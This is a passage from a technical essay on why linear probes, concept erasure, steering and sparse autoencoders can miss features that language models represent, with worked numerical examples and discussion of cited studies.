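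This comparison doesn't show how many neurons contribute to each latent. A latent also isn't necessarily a feature that the model uses, since it is a product of the SAE's own training. But a researcher who had looked for a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge or of errors in code by checking single neurons could easily have concluded that Claude 3 Sonnet had none.

### More features than dimensions

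Superposition is one explanation for why single neurons match so few features. If a network stores more features than it has dimensions, each feature can't have its own neuron, or even a direction at right angles to all the others.

A layer with two neurons can hold three features in this way. Let their directions be A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. When only A is present, the activation is (1, 0), and projecting it onto the three directions gives 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others. A cut-off at zero therefore identifies A, and the same works for B or C alone. The individual neurons are harder to interpret because the first responds to all three features and the second responds to B and C with opposite signs.

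The scheme works as long as the features seldom occur together. With A and B present, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which still gives the right answer. With all three present, the directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0). No decoder could distinguish this from the case where no features are present, so superposition can destroy information as well as hide it.

Features typically interfere with each other much less in larger layers. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. Suppose 300 other features are active at a strength of 1 and have random directions. Their overlaps add random error with a standard deviation of about √300 × 0.016, or 0.27, to the projection for the feature of interest. If that feature also has a strength of 1, a cut-off at 0.5 gives the wrong answer only about 3% of the time.

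A linear probe can therefore still work despite superposition, but it is less reliable for weak or rare features. If the feature's strength were 0.3 instead of 1, the best cut-off would be correct only about 71% of the time. If a full-strength feature occurred on one token in 1,000, an error rate of 3% would produce more than 30 false alarms for each correct detection. A trained probe can do somewhat better than these figures by tilting its direction away from the features that interfere most, but it cannot avoid them all because there are more features than dimensions.

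### Features on a circle

Each feature in these examples has one direction, and a single number gives its strength. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found features that need at least two numbers. They call such a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. By this definition, latitude and longitude could be two independent features, but a position on a circle is one two-dimensional feature.

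A sparse autoencoder tends to split a circular feature among many latents, so "Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" grouped latents with similar directions and examined each group as a whole. The days of the week and the months formed circles in the right order in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

Suppose that the seven days lie at equal distances around a circle. Projecting each of them onto the direction that points to Monday gives these values:

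| Day | Angle from Monday | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 51° | 0.62 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | 103° | −0.22 |
| Thursday, Friday | 154° | −0.90 |

A probe for "Monday" with a cut-off at 0.8 separates Monday perfectly from the other days, and rotating its direction gives equally good probes for the other six. A researcher who finds these seven directions might never notice that the days lie on a circle. A researcher who looks for a single direction that represents the day of the week will not find one, because no direction puts all seven days in calendar order. A linear probe that predicts the day's number, from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, explains at most 66% of the variance, even though the position on the circle determines the day exactly.

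A linear probe also fails on some yes-or-no questions, because a straight line through the circle can only separate one unbroken run of days from the rest. If a clinic opens on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays, a linear probe on these two dimensions can correctly classify at most five of the seven days. This limit applies only when the probe is restricted to the circle. In a real model, the activations for the days may also differ in other dimensions, and six or more dimensions are usually enough to separate any group of days from the others.

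Engels and colleagues tested whether the models used the circles to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 such problems and Llama 3 8B solved 29. The researchers moved the activation for the starting day to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with an average. In the early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has a circle but solved only eight of the problems, so finding a circle does not show that a model can calculate with it.

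They also found that in Mistral 7B, phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" shifted the activation slightly towards Monday, and "very late" shifted it towards Wednesday. This suggested that positions between days might represent the time of day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced the shifts but reached a different conclusion. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times moved the activation around the circle by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of about the same size.

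In the next test, the model completed sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" with an hour. Moving the activation up to halfway around the circle towards the next or previous day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours (about a minute). Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the plane of the circle made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model represented the time of day, but 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside that plane. A search confined to the circle would have missed the encoding that the model used and found only a faint, unused trace.

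Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days of the week are seven separate clusters that happen to lie in a circle, and that the gaps between them probably have no meaning. Their evidence against a continuous scale is strong for time of day, but days of the week are discrete to begin with. The team leaves continuous concepts such as colour to future work.

The clusters were also hard to see in ordinary text. In web page excerpts that ended in the name of a day, the activations for any one day had a typical scatter of 0.65 times the circle's radius, and neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart. If the scatter is normally distributed and equal in all directions, a line between two neighbouring days would classify about 84% of their activations correctly. Most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. Gupta and colleagues removed this shift by substituting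 each day into the same excerpt and subtracting the average of the seven activations. This reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii, so the same line would classify more than 99% of the activations correctly.

### The wrong layer or token

A search with the right labels and geometry can still examine the wrong part of the network. In the calendar problems, the model copied the starting day from the day's token to the final token at layers 15 to 17. Changing the circle at the day's token altered the answer before those layers, but the effect dropped off afterward because the later computation no longer depended on that token. A researcher who tested that token only from layer 20 onward could wrongly conclude that the model did not use the circle.

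Hazineh and colleagues found that linear probes for whether a disc in Othello-GPT's game is "mine" or "yours" were about as accurate in the last two layers as anywhere else. Editing the model's representation of the board in those two layers had no effect on its next move, but edits in the middle layers changed it. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which layer to edit when testing whether a model uses a feature.

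A direction that works at one layer can also fail at a nearby one. In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues trained a probe to find the circle of days at layer 8 and used it to change the starting day. At layer 8, the new answer then scored an average of 2.58 logits higher than the old one (logits are the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities). When they used the same probe at layer 6, the average difference was only 0.03 logits. This null result did not mean that layer 6 lacked the circle, because a probe fitted to the plane that the SAE had found, also at layer 8, produced a difference of 2.32 logits in favour of the new answer at layer 6.

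## What stronger probes and concept erasure can and cannot rule out

When a linear probe finds nothing, researchers can try a more powerful one. Two-layer probes recovered the colours of Othello discs where linear probes had failed, and a larger network might detect encodings that two layers miss. But a powerful probe can also compute a property that the model does not, using whatever information about the text the activations preserve. In that case, the probe's success is weak evidence about the model.

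### A layer holds no more than its input

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, the number of bits by which an activation R reduces the uncertainty about a property T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about T before seeing the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If T is a yes-or-no property and both answers are equally likely, H(T) is 1 bit.

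A network computes its activations from the text by fixed steps. According to the data-processing inequality, such steps can lose information about a property but never add any, so no layer can hold more information about T than the text does. Pimentel and colleagues also assume that no two sentences produce exactly the same activation, which is a mild assumption if one ignores rounding. One could then in principle recover the sentence from the activation, so the activations of BERT, the language model they studied, contain exactly as much information about T as the sentence itself. The argument does not depend on training, so it applies equally to a network with random weights.

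An unlimited probe would succeed on almost any network for any property that the text determines. If a real probe fails on such a property, the failure reflects the limits of the probe or its training data.

The inequality does rule out finding features that the text does not determine. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) looked for the step at which a model's wrong solution to a maths problem becomes unrecoverable. They define this step partly by what the model writes later, so a probe that reads only the solution so far cannot identify it with certainty when the later steps could still turn out differently. They did not measure how often this happens, and they do not use it to explain why their probes failed.

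A real probe gives only a lower bound on the mutual information between a layer's activations and a property T. The bound is the property's entropy, H(T), minus the probe's cross-entropy, which is its average error in bits. If H(T) is 1 bit and the cross-entropy is 0.6 bits, the activations hold at least 0.4 bits about the property. If the probe does no better than outputting 50% every time, its cross-entropy is 1 bit and the bound is zero, so the activations could hold anywhere from 0 to 1 bit. A linear probe for truth fails this way in the toy layer with two numbers per statement, even though those two numbers completely determine whether the statement is true.

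Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best-performing probe, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound on how much information the activations contain. That is right for measuring information, but it does not help determine whether a model has learned a feature, because the result would be the same for trained and untrained networks.

### Information that a given kind of probe can use

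In 2020, Xu and colleagues proposed a measure that depends on who is reading the activations. One first chooses a family V of probes, such as all linear ones. The remaining uncertainty, H_V(T | R), is the average error in bits of the best probe in that family. The usable information is

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

where H_V(T) is the error of the best probe that sees no activation. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information.

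For example, one number in the toy layer records whether the city matches the country, and the other records whether the sentence contains "not". Their product gives the truth of the statement. Suppose a later layer computes this product.

| Activation | Mutual information | Usable by linear probes | Usable by two-layer probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two numbers | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Their product | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

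The later layer holds no new information, but it lets linear probes decode truth. Usable information can therefore increase from one layer to the next, although mutual information cannot. Such an increase is much closer to what people mean when they say that a network computes something.

An experiment can support a claim of absence that is limited to one family of probes, such as "This layer has no linearly usable information about truth." For linear probes, logistic regression reliably finds the best fit to the training data, so the main remaining doubt is whether there were enough data. With a larger probe, training may also fail to find the best fit that the probe's family allows.

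Choosing a family of probes partly means deciding what counts as having a feature. Two-layer probes are a reasonable choice, because the later layers of a language model contain two-layer networks that could read the activations in the same way. A very large probe could compute things that the rest of the model could not, so its success would not show that the model could use the information.

### Control tasks and random networks

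In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to check how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning. In their control task, the researcher gives each word a random label, the same wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The model cannot have learned these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe scores 97% on the real task and 93% on the control, while a smaller one scores 92% and 60%. The smaller probe is less accurate, but its result is better evidence about the model because its selectivity is 32 points rather than 4.

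Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction behind this check. In their framework, a probe that learns the task is no different from a representation that encodes the property. They prefer to compare the activations with a version that keeps only the word's identity. For parts of speech, BERT's activations gave a higher estimate than this baseline in only five of 11 languages. For grammatical relations between words, they gave a higher estimate in every language, but by at most 12%.

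The six languages without an improvement are a null result, but we partly know the true answer. BERT's activations contain at least as much information as the identity of the word, and probably more, since context settles whether a word like "love" is a noun or a verb. Most likely, the difference was too small for these probes to measure.

An untrained network, like the one in *FactoryBench*, is a harder test. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using the activations of BERT and of 20 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat random guessing, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, the results were distinguishable only at the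 middle layers.

Random weights can do this well because they give each word a distinctive activation. The researchers averaged the activations over each sentence, so a probe could probably learn which words make a review negative even without BERT's training.

The result for reviews does not show that BERT's training taught it nothing about sentiment. The test computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well)/(1 + number of random networks)

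With 20 random networks, p cannot fall below 1/21, or 0.048. If even one random network matches the trained one, p rises to 0.095, above the usual 5% threshold. A trained layer that beats 95% of all random networks has only a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of beating all 20, and one that beats 99% has an 82% chance. With 99 random networks, the layer that beats 99% would pass more than 99% of the time, because up to four could match it and p would still be no higher than 5%. The trained BERT's advantage also grew in the later layers, which suggests that a larger test might have found something there.

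Causal methods can have the same problem. Causal abstraction matches parts of a network to steps of a proposed algorithm. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues that existing methods of causal abstraction can, in general, produce explanations even for random networks. If the map between network and algorithm may be any nonlinear function, the map itself can perform the algorithm's computation.

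Widening the family of probes therefore raises both the sensitivity s, the chance of finding a feature that is present, and the false positive rate f, the chance of finding one that the network never learned. Suppose a narrow probe has s = 30% and f = 5%, a wide one has s = 95% and f = 90%, and a researcher initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the network has the feature.

| Probe | Belief after a success | Belief after a failure |
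|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 72% | 24% |
| Wide | 31% | 18% |

A failure of the wide probe would be the better evidence that the feature is absent, but the probe would fail in only one in ten of the cases where it is absent. Because it would succeed in the other nine, its successes are almost no evidence that the feature is present. Comparing the wide probe with a control task or random networks lowers f, the chance of success when the feature is absent. It also lowers s, the chance of success when the feature is present, because a real feature must now raise the probe's performance above what it can achieve without the feature.

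Subhnil and colleagues set such a standard in advance. They trained a probe on the activations of two Qwen3 models to predict whether a solution was correct, and required it to beat the best predictor that didn't use activations by 0.05. They used the same ranking measure as Poulis and colleagues did for truth probes, in which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe scored 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only 11 simple features of the text, such as the number and length of sentences, scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The probe's advantage was clearly above zero and clearly below 0.05, so the study measured a small effect even though the probe failed the standard.

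### How many examples a probe needs

A probe from a suitable family can still fail because it has too few informative examples. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, trained linear probes to tell which of two demographic groups a text mentions, such as men or women. When every text contained an explicit marker such as "man" or "woman", the probes had a ranking score of 1.000 for all 24 combinations of four attributes and six language models. When only 30% of the texts had a marker and the rest had random labels, the scores for the same models fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

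A simple model explains the drop. Let α be the share of texts with a marker. Let s be the distance between the average activations of the two marked groups, measured in standard deviations (this s is a distance, not the sensitivity). The unmarked texts lie halfway between the groups. Now pick one random text from each group:

- With probability α², both have markers, and the best probe ranks them correctly with probability Φ(s/√2).
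- With probability 2α(1 − α), only one has a marker, and the probability of a correct ranking is Φ(s/(2√2)).
- With probability (1 − α)², neither has a marker, and the ranking is a coin toss.

Adding these up gives the best possible score. For α = 0.3 and a large s, it is 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755, slightly above what the real probes achieved. Hai and Li prove that no classifier, linear or nonlinear, can do better under these assumptions.

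A probe with no signal would score 0.5 on average, but on n test texts, split evenly between the groups, its score varies with a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n). For 300 texts this is 0.033. The true score must be far enough above 0.5 to stand out from this variation. For weak signals, the smallest detectable share of marked texts is

α* ≈ 2.05 (z₁ + z₂)/(s√n)

where z₁ depends on the false positive rate and z₂ on the desired chance of detection. A false positive rate of 5% gives z₁ = 1.64, and an 80% chance of detection gives z₂ = 0.84. With 300 texts and s = 1, the formula gives 2.05 × 2.48/17.3, or about 29%. If 15% of the texts had markers, a null result would be likely even though the model represents the attribute.

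Once s reaches about 6, separating the groups further hardly helps, because the probe already ranks nearly every marked text correctly. The threshold is then about (z₁ + z₂)/√(3n), which is 8% for 300 texts. This formula applies to the explicit markers that Hai and Li tested, where s was between 8 and 40. If only 1% of the texts had a marker, even the best possible probe would need about 21,000 test texts. A trained probe needs more, because it must learn the right direction from limited data. On artificial data, trained probes needed a share of marked texts two to two and a half times the theoretical threshold.

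More flexible probes performed worse. Hai and Li compared three kinds of probe in 72 settings with 300 texts each. Since every setting contained marked texts, the share of settings with a detection estimates each probe's sensitivity.

| Probe | Detections in 72 settings | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 69 | 96% |
| Small neural network | 53 | 74% |
| Kernel classifier | 46 | 64% |

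A nonlinear probe can detect more kinds of encoding than a linear probe, but with 300 examples it often missed an attribute that a linear probe found. So when a researcher reports that "even a nonlinear probe" failed, the number of examples matters as much as the type of probe.

Noisy labels can also hide a feature. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe on the smaller Qwen3 model to find the step at which a solution becomes unrecoverable. They trained it ten times and tested each version on the same 2,289 solutions. None beat a rule that predicted the step from the solution's length alone. The ten probes were split into two groups of five, which differed in how much weight one part of the training received. When the researchers averaged the predictions within each group, one of the two averages beat the length rule. The model probably contained at least some of the information, but each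 probe alone was too noisy to show it.

Subhnil and colleagues think the labels were the main problem. They located each step by having the model finish the solution only 4 to 16 times from every second step, so many labels were probably slightly wrong. For about half the solutions, the probe's final reading also came from an earlier step than intended. The team fairly concludes that the activations may still encode the step.

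### Erasing a feature on purpose

Researchers rarely know for certain that a feature is absent, so it is hard to check what results a probe gives when the feature is missing. Concept erasure creates such cases by editing the activations until a chosen kind of probe can no longer read the feature from them.

Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this in rounds:

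1. Train a linear classifier to predict the feature, which gives a direction w.
2. Remove from every activation its component along w.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited activations, and repeat until it does no better than chance.

One round of removal is often not enough to erase a feature. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, h₁ and h₂. On average, h₁ is 1 when the feature is present and −1 when it is absent, while h₂ is 0 in both cases. Both vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The best linear classifier uses h₁ − 0.5h₂, because subtracting part of h₂ cancels some of the noise in h₁, and it is correct 88% of the time. After the researcher removes that direction, a new classifier is still correct 65% of the time. A second round removes the only remaining direction, which sets both numbers to zero and erases everything the layer encoded,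 including the feature.

LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, avoids this damage. It relies on the fact that a linear probe can learn nothing about a feature if the average activation is the same with and without it, as with the colours of Othello discs. LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the activations. If d is the difference between the two averages, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and μ is their overall average, the edit is

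h′ = h − d · (w · (h − μ))/(w · d), with w = Σ⁻¹d

In the example, this replaces the first number with half of the second and leaves the second, along with whatever else it encodes, unchanged. A linear probe can then recover no information about the feature.

Nonlinear classifiers can still separate classes whose average activations are equal. In the toy layer, the average activation is (0, 0) for both true and false statements, so LEACE would remove nothing, but a two-layer probe would still classify every statement correctly. Differences in spread also remain after erasure. If a number averages zero in both classes but has a standard deviation of 1 in one and 3 in the other, a linear probe learns nothing from it, while a rule based on its distance from zero is correct 74% of the time. Hai and Li cite earlier work in which linear methods for removing bias masked the information instead of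 deleting it.

Another approach trains the network itself to defeat a classifier, called the adversary, that predicts the feature from the network's activations. Elazar and Goldberg tested this in 2018 with the race, gender and age of people who had written short texts. By the end of training, the adversary did no better than chance, but a new classifier trained on the same activations could still recover the attributes. The network had learned to evade one classifier, and that classifier's failure was little evidence that others would fail.

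Even linear erasure can be incomplete on new inputs. In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) trained probes to distinguish biographies of surgeons from those of nurses. In the training data, 90% of the surgeons were of one gender and 90% of the nurses were of the other. Klein then edited biographies to change only the person's gender. In Qwen2.5-7B, this shifted an ordinary probe's score by 22% of the gap between surgeons and nurses. Erasing gender from the activations before training the probe reduced the shift to 7% and barely changed the probe's accuracy on the occupations. The remaining 7% probably arose because the gender directions that Klein estimated from the training texts did not fully match the changes that the edits caused. A hidden nonlinear encoding cannot explain it, since the probe was linear.

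An edit can defeat every possible classifier only if it makes the distribution of activations the same with and without the feature. When the text determines the feature, activations that still identify the text also reveal the feature, so erasure that preserves most of the information about the text will usually leave something for a strong enough probe to find. A probe's failure after erasure confirms that the edit worked against that kind of probe, on inputs like those used for the edit.

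### Steering where decoding failed

Sometimes an intervention works even when every decoder fails. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model carry out a task. Nadaf computed each vector by averaging a model's activations over 15 prompts with worked examples of a task and subtracting the average over 15 prompts without examples. Adding this vector to the activation for a new prompt often led the model to give the right answer. Nadaf tested 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's first letter, in each of six models, for a total of 72 combinations.

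Nadaf first looked for the answers with the logit lens, which uses the model's own final step to turn activations from earlier layers into next-token predictions. Nadaf counted the lens as successful if the right token was among its top ten predictions for more than 10% of the examples at some layer, and expected it to fail wherever steering failed. Steering worked but the lens failed in ten combinations, while the lens worked but steering failed in only three.

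Correcting for differences in scale between layers changed little, but a two-layer probe found the answer in five of the ten combinations. In the clearest case, the first letter of a word in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, the lens missed an encoding that the probe could read. The right letter was in the lens's top ten for 8% of the examples and in the probe's top ten for 91%, compared with 35% for a control probe trained on shuffled answers.

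All three decoders failed in the other five combinations. Nadaf describes these as the strongest form of the finding, but they are weaker evidence than they seem because three of them concern the typical colours of objects. In those three, the probe had the right colour among its top ten guesses in more than 80% of the examples, but this counted as a failure because the control probe did at least as well. Ten guesses cover nearly all the common colours, so the control scored between 88% and 99% across the six models, and even a perfect probe could have beaten it by only 1 to 12 percentage points. Scoring only the probe's first guess would have been a better test.

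The other two null results rest on very few words. The first is for first letters in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where Nadaf had 86 words and kept a fifth of them, about 17, for testing. The probe beat its control by 2 percentage points, short of the required 5. With 17 words, an accuracy of 35% has a standard error of about 12 points, so the test could not reliably distinguish a 2-point margin from one of 5 or even 15. The second is for synonyms in the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, with 88 words. This kind of probe can only give answers it has seen in training, so if few of the synonyms occur twice, it had little chance of naming the right ones in the test, whatever the activations encoded.

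Steering was also scored more leniently than decoding. It counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next few tokens, while the lens was scored only on the next token. With the vector added, the lens had the right first letter among its top ten for at most 3.5% of examples at every layer of the base Llama model, yet steering had an average accuracy of 36% on this task. At the last layer, the lens should nearly match the model's own next-token prediction, so many of the steering successes probably came from later tokens. Some may have come from the model repeating the word, which always contains its own first letter.

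The stronger cases of steering without decoding need a different explanation. For capitals in the base Llama model, steering reached 88% accuracy and the lens 6%. Nadaf argues that a function vector carries an instruction for the task rather than the answer. When Nadaf applied the lens to the function vectors, even those with more than 90% steering accuracy produced mostly unrelated tokens. The vectors also worked best in early layers, 20 or more layers before the lens could usually read an answer.

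On this account, steering and decoding tested different claims. Decoding tested whether the answer was present in the model's activations without the added vector. The vector may have caused later layers to compute an answer they would not otherwise have computed, in which case the decoders correctly found nothing. Successful steering disproves the claim that the model cannot do the task on any input, but it does not show that the answer was present before the intervention.

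## Concepts missing from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary

Researchers can only train a probe for a property they have already named and labelled. Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires no labels, and researchers can then search its dictionary for any concept. If no latent matches, the model may still represent the concept. SAE training leaves some concepts out of the dictionary, and the latents it learns for others fail to activate on some inputs where one would expect them to.

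### What the training rewards

Let fᵢ be the activity of latent i on an activation x, dᵢ its direction, and x̂ the activation that the SAE rebuilds from them. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs to minimise the average over tokens of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The squared length is the reconstruction error, and the sum is a penalty on activity, which keeps most latents at zero. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

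A latent is worth having only if it reduces the error by more than it adds in penalty. Suppose a concept occurs on a share p of tokens, and each time adds a vector of length g to the activation, at right angles to everything else. Without a latent for it, the SAE makes an error of g² on each of those tokens. With a latent of activity a, the loss on each is (g − a)² + λa, which is smallest at a = g − λ/2. The latent therefore lowers the average loss by

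p(g − λ/2)²

provided that g is greater than λ/2. If g is smaller, the best activity is zero, and the concept never earns a latent however often it occurs.

With λ = 0.2, a latent for a concept of strength 1 saves 0.81p, while a latent for one of strength 0.3 saves 0.04p. The weaker concept would have to occur about 20 times as often for its latent to save as much. A concept of strength 0.1 or less would get no latent, however large the dictionary.

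Templeton and colleagues used λ = 5, which makes the cut-off λ/2 equal to 2.5. They first scaled the activations so that their average squared length equalled the number of dimensions, which Anthropic has not disclosed for Claude 3 Sonnet. If it were 4,096, a typical activation would have a length of 64, and the cut-off would be about 4% of that length.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show that if all concepts are equally strong, the best dictionary with N latents covers exactly the N most frequent concepts. Their model assumes that each latent represents a single concept and that concept directions are at right angles to each other. They acknowledge that real SAEs violate both assumptions, but the prediction about frequency fits what Templeton and colleagues found.

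### London boroughs and rare elements

Templeton and colleagues tested how completely their dictionaries covered families of concepts, such as cities or chemical elements. For each concept, they gave Claude a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude wrote a description of what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether any description named the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing the latent responded to. A latent for mid-20th-century physicists and "especially" Feynman just met this standard, while one for mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman did not.

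Claude could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. In the largest dictionary, with 34 million latents, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, or roughly 19 of 32. Because Claude clearly knew all of them, this figure is a rough estimate of the search's sensitivity for concepts about as common as a London borough. In the earlier example, which started with a 30% belief that the feature was present, a failed search with this sensitivity lowered that belief to 15%.

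Some of the missing boroughs may have had latents that the search overlooked. Up to 300 latents were typically active on a token, but the search covered only five. It would also have missed a latent that was active on an earlier token or had a poor description. The test therefore measured the dictionary and the search together, which is what matters to someone using both.

Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (elements, cities, animals and foods) and compared whether each concept had a latent with how often its name occurred in text similar to the SAE's training data. Common concepts nearly always had latents, and rare ones usually did not. A concept had a 50% chance of having a latent at a frequency that was always slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. A latent counted as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens,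 and the share of dead latents rose steeply with dictionary size.

| Latents in the dictionary | Live latents | Frequency for a 50% chance, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 1.0 million | 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live latents to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. That is over 80 times as many live latents as the largest SAE had. If 65% of latents were dead, as in that SAE, the dictionary would need nearly three billion in total. Each latent has one weight per dimension for reading the activation and another for rebuilding it, so even one billion latents would require about 8 trillion weights for a layer with 4,096 dimensions, roughly 1,000 times as many as Llama-3.1-8B has.

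The training text would have to grow too. Templeton and colleagues suggest that a concept may need to appear in that text some fixed number of times for an SAE to learn it. If that number were 1,000, learning a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require a trillion tokens.

Rarer concepts may be missing more often because the SAE's training data contained too few examples for it to learn a latent for them, or because Claude itself never learned them well. Templeton and colleagues could not separate these explanations, because they trained the SAEs on text very similar to Claude's own training data. Claude's detailed answers about the boroughs make the second explanation unlikely in that case.

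They also warn that a concept without a latent of its own may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, a dictionary might have no latent for New York City but have one for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state. A search for a New York City latent would fail, although a simple rule combining the other two would identify the city every time.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

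The reconstructions for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variance in its activations, so up to 35% was missing from the latents. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this missing part in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They subtracted each reconstruction from the original activation to get an error vector, then fitted a linear map to predict the error from the activation.

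If an activation contains a feature along some direction and the dictionary has no latent for it, the reconstruction error should contain that feature's contribution, which a linear map can predict from the original activation. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. Much of the error is therefore consistent with linear features that the dictionaries lacked.

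The rest of the error, the nonlinear part, stayed about the same size in the middle layers of Gemma 2 as the dictionaries grew, provided that the number of active latents per token stayed the same. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on this part, the latents were harder to interpret than those from the linear part. Still, removing either part from the activations made the language model's predictions worse, roughly in proportion to the size of the part removed. A larger dictionary of the same kind would probably recover some of the missing linear features, but it might never recover whatever the nonlinear part contains.

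They also found that larger SAEs did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. So if a researcher fails to find a feature in a small dictionary and then in a large one, the two failures are not independent, and the second adds less evidence than the larger dictionary's size suggests.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives which features a perfectly trained dictionary can leave in its reconstruction error. Roughly, a feature can stay there if it varies freely while each of the existing latents is off. If a feature occurs only when some latent is on, training shifts part of it into that latent, so it can't stay in the error.

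Suppose every mention of a dog adds (1, 0) to the activation, mentions of labradors also add (0, 1), and one dog in ten is a labrador. If the dictionary has only one latent for all of these tokens, its best direction is about (1, 0.1), which is the dog direction tilted slightly towards labradors. A search for a labrador latent would find only a latent for dogs. A feature unrelated to anything in the dictionary would not tilt any latent in this way.

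Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimal dictionary, and they apply to an idealised version of the training problem. Real SAEs compute their latent activities with a simple encoder that may be suboptimal, so they can also miss features for other reasons.

### One concept spread over many latents

The frequency rule assumes that one latent is enough for each concept, but curved features, such as the circle of weekdays, can take up many more. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs to reconstruct points on a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, up to several dozen, with each latent covering a shorter arc. If a common feature uses up latents in this way, fewer remain for rare concepts.

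How serious this becomes depends on two rates. Suppose that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a curved feature falls as n^−β when n latents cover it. If β is smaller than α, the number of features that a large dictionary of N latents finds grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large would find only five times as many features. In one simulation, the most common feature was also the only curved one. An SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features and used the other 97 million latents to represent the curved one.

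Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs are affected. The values in this example are plausible, because latent frequencies in two Gemma 2 SAEs suggest an α between about 0.5 and 0.7, and β was roughly 0.05 for hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions. But every point on these spheres was the same distance from the centre. When the researchers let the distance vary, as it probably does in real models, the SAEs stopped benefiting from additional latents after about two per dimension. If latents had crowded onto a few curved features in Gemma 2, many would have had a near-duplicate. The researchers found only between 10 and 100 such latents in some dictionaries, and in the one they examined closely, the near-duplicates were all dead. Overall, this evidence counts more against the problem occurring in language models than for it.

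A search that examines latents one at a time can miss curved features, even if they use few latents. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved arrangements for concepts such as age, temperature and colour in Llama 3.1 8B. They describe two ways an SAE can represent such a concept. A small group of latents can be active together across the concept's whole range, like coordinates, or each latent can cover a limited part of the range. Real SAEs mixed the two, with some parts of the range split finely and others covered by several overlapping latents.

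A researcher looking for temperature might therefore find latents for freezing weather, mild days and ovens, but none for temperature itself. Bhalla and colleagues argue that researchers should instead look for groups of latents, by measuring which ones tend to be active together or to exclude each other. This method recovered the curved features that the team had put into artificial data. It was less reliable in real models because some latents respond to several concepts.

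### Different runs and different text

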